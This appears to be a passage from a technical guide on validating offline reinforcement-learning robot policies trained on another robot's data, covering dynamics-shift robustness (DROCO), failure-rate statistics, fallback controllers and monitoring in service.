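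All these corrections use $Y$, the candidate's score on the real system, which an engineer with only logs does not have. Mandyam and colleagues replace it with the reweighted return of logged runs, $w(\tau)G(\tau)$, which brings back the importance weights. On HalfCheetah, their corrected interval was 281.8 wide, compared with 281.9 for importance sampling without generated runs. Adding generated runs to the importance-sampling estimate without the correction cut the width to 151.9, but the interval missed the true return. Their method did better in a simulated sepsis ward, where outcomes are random and the model was good. There, the width fell from 1.58 to 1.19.

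## What should be tested before a safety-sensitive deployment?

The checks described so far compare the source log with the target log. By the day of deployment, the target may have changed since its log was recorded, because a joint has worn, the battery has aged or someone has bolted a camera to the torso. In that case, neither log describes the system the policy will control.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* includes an experiment on this second mismatch. The target data was D4RL's full expert dataset for the standard Hopper. The source data was a million expert transitions from a Hopper whose upper joint was almost locked and whose foot joint had lost 60% of its range. The researchers trained a policy on both datasets with IGDF, the contrastive filter, and then tested it on the target robot with restricted joints. The policy lost 40.9%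 of its return under a medium restriction and 72.4% under a hard one, although the source data came from a Hopper with restricted joints.

The researchers repeated the training with a tenth of the target data and all of the source data. The new policy lost a larger share of its return at every level of restriction. When they changed the robot's body slightly instead of its joints, the new policy lost 66.9% of its return, compared with 21.8% for the policy trained on the full target log. They suggest that a small log gives a less accurate picture of the target's dynamics and that the policy overfits to it. A tenth of this dataset is about 100,000 transitions, twenty times the 5,000 used in most of the earlier experiments. Policies trained on 5,000 transitions may be even more fragile, but the researchers did not test this, and they studied only one robot and one algorithm.

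### Training for the worst nearby outcome

The same paper proposes a method, DROCO, that prepares the policy for such changes during training. Target transitions keep the ordinary Bellman backup. For a source transition, the backup replaces the value of the recorded next state with the lowest value of any state within a distance $\epsilon$ of it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{\bar{s}\,:\, d(s',\bar{s}) \le \epsilon} V(\bar{s}).$$

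If $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach the ditch from its far side, a source jump is worth 0 instead of 10. But a radius that large may also reach the ditch from the path around it, and then walking around looks just as bad.

The first guarantee rests on two assumptions. The radius must be large enough to include every next state that the target could produce from the same state and action. The Q-function must also change by at most $K_Q$ per unit of distance between states. The learned value is then never too high on the source data, and it is too low by at most

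$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon K_Q}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon K_Q = 1$, the guarantee allows an underestimate of 198, which is nearly the whole range of possible values when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The guarantee therefore rules out overestimates, but the estimate could still be too low by almost any amount.

The second guarantee is that the policy earns at least its learned value if the target's dynamics change after training by no more than a distance $c$. This distance is what remains of the radius $\epsilon$ after subtracting the distance between the source's and target's next states. If those states are 0.06 apart and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, then $c$ is 0.04. If they are exactly $\epsilon$ apart, $c$ is 0 and the guarantee covers no further change. An engineer can't verify any of this from the source logs, because they don't record where the target robot would have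 landed.

In practice, DROCO trains seven forward models on the target log and uses the lowest value among their predicted next states, $V_{\min}$, in place of the minimum over a radius:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\big[V(s') - \beta\,(V(s') - V_{\min})\big].$$

This uses the worst prediction at $\beta = 1$ and is the ordinary backup at $\beta = 0$. The researchers chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset. In 25 of 32 cases they chose a value below 1, most often 0.1, which is a much milder correction than the theory describes. At the ditch, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would lower the value of a source jump from 10 to about 9. The robot would still jump, and would walk round only if $\beta$ exceeded 0.4.

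DROCO nevertheless does well in the experiments, where the target domain is the unmodified robot and has a tenth of the D4RL data. When the source robot has restricted joints, DROCO averages 69.1 over 16 tasks, compared with 60.6 for OTDF and 57.8 for pooled IQL. When the source robot has an altered body, the averages are 72.9, 64.1 and 61.4.

The researchers then disturbed the target environment. The table gives scores for a HalfCheetah whose source data came from an expert with a nearly locked thigh joint. These scores were calculated from the undisturbed scores and the percentage losses. In the last column, every step ends in the nearby state that the policy's Q-function rates lowest.

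| Method | Undisturbed | Slightly altered body | Worst nearby next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| OTDF | 79.6 | 29.9 | 21.0 |
| IGDF | 47.6 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

An engineer who tested only the undisturbed robot would choose OTDF, which has the best undisturbed score but loses almost three quarters of its return in the last column. The scores in that column are not strictly comparable, because each Q-function selects its own disturbances and a faulty one may select harmless states. All these tests required a simulator of the target. An engineer who has only logs can disturb a learned model instead, but that model's errors will affect the results.

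### Harm that the average hides

Suppose one controller scores 3,000 in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run it hits a bystander and scores zero. A slower controller scores 2,900 every time. The first has the higher overall average, 2,970, but over the worst 5% of runs it averages 2,400, compared with 2,900 for the second.

The Hopper results above leave the same question open because they include only return. Since a fall ends a Hopper run, a 72.4% loss in return could mean that every run ended early, or that about seven in ten ended almost immediately and the rest earned full return. Fixing the first problem would require a better gait, while fixing the second would require finding what triggers the falls.

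Zhang and colleagues found a conflict of this kind while developing their bus controller. Its reward counted the time passengers spent waiting and riding, and some versions of the controller reduced that total while leaving more passengers with unfinished journeys. The simulation stops after 24,000 seconds, so passengers still waiting at that point add no further time to the total. The team responded with a fixed rule, the 60-second hold for lightly loaded buses with no bus behind them. The rule cut average passenger time by 3.7% and reduced unfinished journeys from 655 to 578 per simulated day, which was still about one passenger in 30.

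Safe reinforcement learning builds such requirements into the problem by adding a cost, for example 1 for each fall. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets out two versions. One limits the expected discounted cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le \kappa.$$

A safety constraint can limit the expected discounted total of violations over a run, or it can apply to every state separately, through a function $h(s)$ that is positive wherever the state violates the constraint. Under the first version, a limit of 0.1 lets a robot fall early in one run out of ten. It allows late falls even more often, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a fall at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a fall at the start. A test should therefore count falls without discounting them.

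Neither version protects against changed dynamics if the cost estimate comes from pooled logs. At the ditch, ten of the 1,000 recorded jumps end in a fall, so the estimated cost of jumping is 0.01 falls. On the target robot, the actual cost is 1. The jump would still be allowed under a limit of 0.05, because the limit is applied to the estimate. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that allows the cost limit to change after deployment, which is useful when a regulator or operator tightens it. But a tighter limit would rule out the jump only if it were below 0.01.

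For a walking robot, the test record should include falls, unfinished tasks, every supervisor intervention, the closest approach to a person, and how far and for how long the robot exceeded its torque or speed limits. Near misses should be counted separately because they happen more often than accidents and reveal a problem sooner. The record should also include the worst run and the number of runs, since the worst of 1,000 will usually look worse than the worst of ten.

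### How many runs without a failure?

If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
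| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Five runs without a fall are therefore compatible with a robot that falls nearly half the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 runs if none fail, or 473 if one fails and the engineer decided in advance to allow one failure.

Good policies can also fail this test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, completes 299 runs without a failure only 74% of the time. Adjusting the policy after a failed run creates a new policy, so the count restarts at zero. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a policy passes by chance. If three successive versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 14%.

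The unit of a failure rate matters because a low rate per run can mean a high chance of failure per hour. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and each run lasts 1,000 steps, a run takes 20 seconds and an hour of work contains 180 runs. A failure rate of 1% per run then means an 84% chance of at least one failure per hour, and a rate of 0.1% means a 16% chance.

The runs also have to be independent. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,350 fresh episodes, but many shared the same simulated traffic and passengers, so the team treated them as ten independent blocks. The new rule reduced passenger time in all ten and kept the completion rate within a margin set beforehand. If the rule had no effect on passenger time, all ten blocks would show a reduction about once in 1,000 attempts. The result is good evidence of an improvement, but it reveals little about rare failures. Even if none of the ten blocks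 had a failure, the upper bound on the share of blocks with one would be 26%, however many episodes each block contained. Likewise, 299 runs on one floor in one afternoon are weak evidence of how a policy will perform on a wet floor on a cold morning.

The standard deviations in research papers usually describe the spread in scores among several policies trained by the same algorithm from different random seeds. DROCO's score for Hopper with stiff-jointed expert data is 89.3 with a standard deviation of 9.6, so one of its policies could easily score below 80. The trials therefore have to use the exact network that will go into service.

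### An order for the checks

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort, so that a poor policy fails before it runs near people. The first six steps need no new runs of the real system.

1. Set aside whole target runs before any training, and write down the pass marks. Later steps need target data that training has not touched, and a pass mark chosen after the result is too easy to meet. This is also the time to compare the two systems' sensors. In the DROCO experiments, errors of up to one standard deviation in the recorded states of 30% of source transitions lowered the average score on eight tasks from 74.4 to 41.7. Replacing the rewards with random numbers in the same share of transitions lowered it only to 70.9.
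2. Measure the dynamics gap between the logs, and measure it again for the actions that the trained policy would choose. This shows which of those actions the target log covers at all.
3. Test the inverse and forward models on the held-out target runs. Together they can suggest whether the systems differ in their motors or in how they move without them, and so whether correcting the source actions could help.
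4. Train the same algorithm several times, from target-only to fully pooled, and change the source weight, the share of the training loss given to source transitions, each time. This mixing sweep shows how far the policy depends on the source. The engineer should compare the policies' actions on held-out target states as well as their estimated returns, because the estimates may share an error.
5. Bound the return using target runs only. A poor result can eliminate a candidate, but a handful of runs cannot approve one.
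6. Perturb the dynamics in a simulator or a learned model. The first perturbations should match the variation between target runs from different days, and later ones should grow until the policy fails. The point of failure indicates how much wear the policy can tolerate.
7. Run supervised trials with a fallback controller. Only here does anyone observe the policy's own failures on the real system.
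8. Monitor prediction error in service, because the system will go on changing.

The results are more useful when read together. In the table, a "flat sweep" means that the policy and its estimated return barely change as the source weight varies.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap, flat sweep | The systems differ where the policy rarely goes or where the difference costs little | Confirm that the gap is small at the policy's own actions, then continue with the lowest source weight |
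| Large gap, estimated return rises with source weight | Source next states are inflating the values | Reject estimates that use source data, and keep source next states out of the backup |
| Small gap, policy changes sharply with source weight | The target log is too thin, and the source fills the holes | Collect target runs in the states where the actions change |
| No target data at the policy's main actions | Nobody has measured the gap there | Do not deploy; collect runs or restrict the policy |
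| Normal inverse error, high forward error | The motors match, but a force such as gravity differs | Replace source next states; correcting the actions will not help |
| High estimated return, very low lower bound | There are too few target runs | Do not approve the policy on this evidence |
| Good return, collapse under a mild perturbation | The policy has no margin for wear | Retrain for robustness, or limit service to the tested conditions |
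| Good average, a few terrible runs | A rare situation triggers the harm | Find the trigger, add a rule, and restart the trials |
| No falls, frequent takeovers | The fallback is doing the work | Count each takeover as a failure |

### Trials on the real system

Kim and colleagues state that safety-critical uses of TCE require validation in the real environment before deployment, because the method trains on generated transitions. The same reasoning applies to a policy trained mostly on another robot's transitions.

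Liu and colleagues are among the few researchers who took this last step, using a quadruped robot. When stairs were in the robot's way, correcting the rewards for the dynamics gap increased the average distance it covered by 59% with medium source data and by 22–23% with two better datasets. These are useful results for the method, but an average distance doesn't distinguish a robot that always halts at the first stair from one that sometimes climbs it and sometimes falls off.

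A missing sensor can also rule out a check. The real quadruped could not record its own coordinates, so its log contained no rewards. DARA did not need them, because its classifiers use only states and actions. But no one could have estimated a policy's return from that log, so step 5 would have been impossible. A team that wants such an estimate has to install position tracking before it starts recording.

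A fallback controller makes trials less dangerous. It is a simple program that takes over when a sensor reading crosses a limit and, for example, makes the robot crouch. Its trigger should not depend on the policy's Q-values, which may be high even for a dangerous action such as jumping into a ditch.

The trigger also has to fit the target's dynamics. A robot modelled as a rigid pendulum with its mass 0.5 metres above its feet takes about 0.68 seconds to fall from rest at a tilt of 2 degrees to a tilt of 20 degrees. A trigger at 10 degrees leaves 0.16 seconds to react before the robot reaches 20 degrees, and a trigger at 5 degrees leaves 0.32. These times are proportional to the square root of the height, so a robot half as tall has 29% less time. A trigger angle that worked on the source robot may therefore leave too little time on one with shorter thighs.

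The fallback needs its own trials, including deliberate handovers both in mid-stride and from a standing start. Measuring the takeover rate and the fallback's failure rate separately can take fewer runs than measuring the rate of harm directly. If 59 runs pass without a takeover and 29 handovers all succeed, the takeover rate is below 5% and the fallback's failure rate is below 10%, each with 95% confidence. Together, these 88 tests suggest a rate of harm below 0.5%, with at least 90% confidence. Showing this directly would take 460 runs without harm. The combined estimate holds only if the trigger catches every fall and the staged handovers are as difficult as real ones.

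A hospital that wants to adopt a dosing policy trained on another hospital's patients has fewer ways to test it, since nobody can provoke a crisis in a patient to test the fallback. It can begin by running the policy without showing doctors the recommendations. This shows how often the policy recommends a dose that no doctor there would give, and how well a model trained on the available logs predicts the next blood pressure reading. It cannot show how patients would have responded to the policy's dose when their doctors chose a different one. In the next stage, doctors might see each recommendation and be able to reject it, and each rejection on safety grounds would count as a takeover.

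Hospital logs also make the dynamics gap harder to interpret. Doctors give larger doses to patients who look sicker, and if the records leave out what the doctors saw, large doses will seem to cause poor outcomes. Two hospitals with different prescribing habits could then appear to have different dynamics even if their patients respond identically. Liu and colleagues did not test their method on patient records, so their results provide little evidence of how well it would work despite this problem.

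### Monitoring in service

After deployment, a monitor can detect changes in dynamics by comparing the predictions of a forward model trained on target data with the sensor readings that follow. A worn joint or a new payload should increase the prediction error, possibly before the robot falls.

Alarms based on single steps are impractical. At 50 decisions a second, a threshold that normal operation exceeds once in 1,000 steps produces 180 false alarms an hour. If the monitor instead averages the error over ten-second windows, a threshold that one normal window in 1,000 exceeds produces a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. Averaging also makes small, lasting changes detectable. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to distinguish from noise in a single step, but in the average of 900 independent readings it equals three standard errors. Consecutive readings from a walking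 robot are far from independent, so detection takes longer than the 18 seconds needed to collect 900 readings.

The original target log is too small to set the threshold. At this rate, its 5,000 transitions last 100 seconds, or ten windows, which is too few to detect something that happens once in 1,000 windows. The 299 supervised runs of 20 seconds each add about 600 more. Even then the threshold will be provisional, and the engineer should revise it as normal service adds data.

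The monitor should report errors separately for each joint and for flight and ground contact, since an average over the whole robot can hide a fault in one ankle. It will react to some harmless changes and miss dangerous ones in situations the robot has not yet encountered. It is too slow to stop a fall that takes two thirds of a second, so the tilt trigger has to stay active. A sustained alarm is a reason to slow the robot down or hand control to the fallback until someone finds the cause.

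Data from the trials are better for training than anything in the original logs because they show the target robot doing the actual job. But retraining on them produces a different policy, which those trials did not test. If the policy updates automatically every night, the robot starts work each morning with an untested policy.
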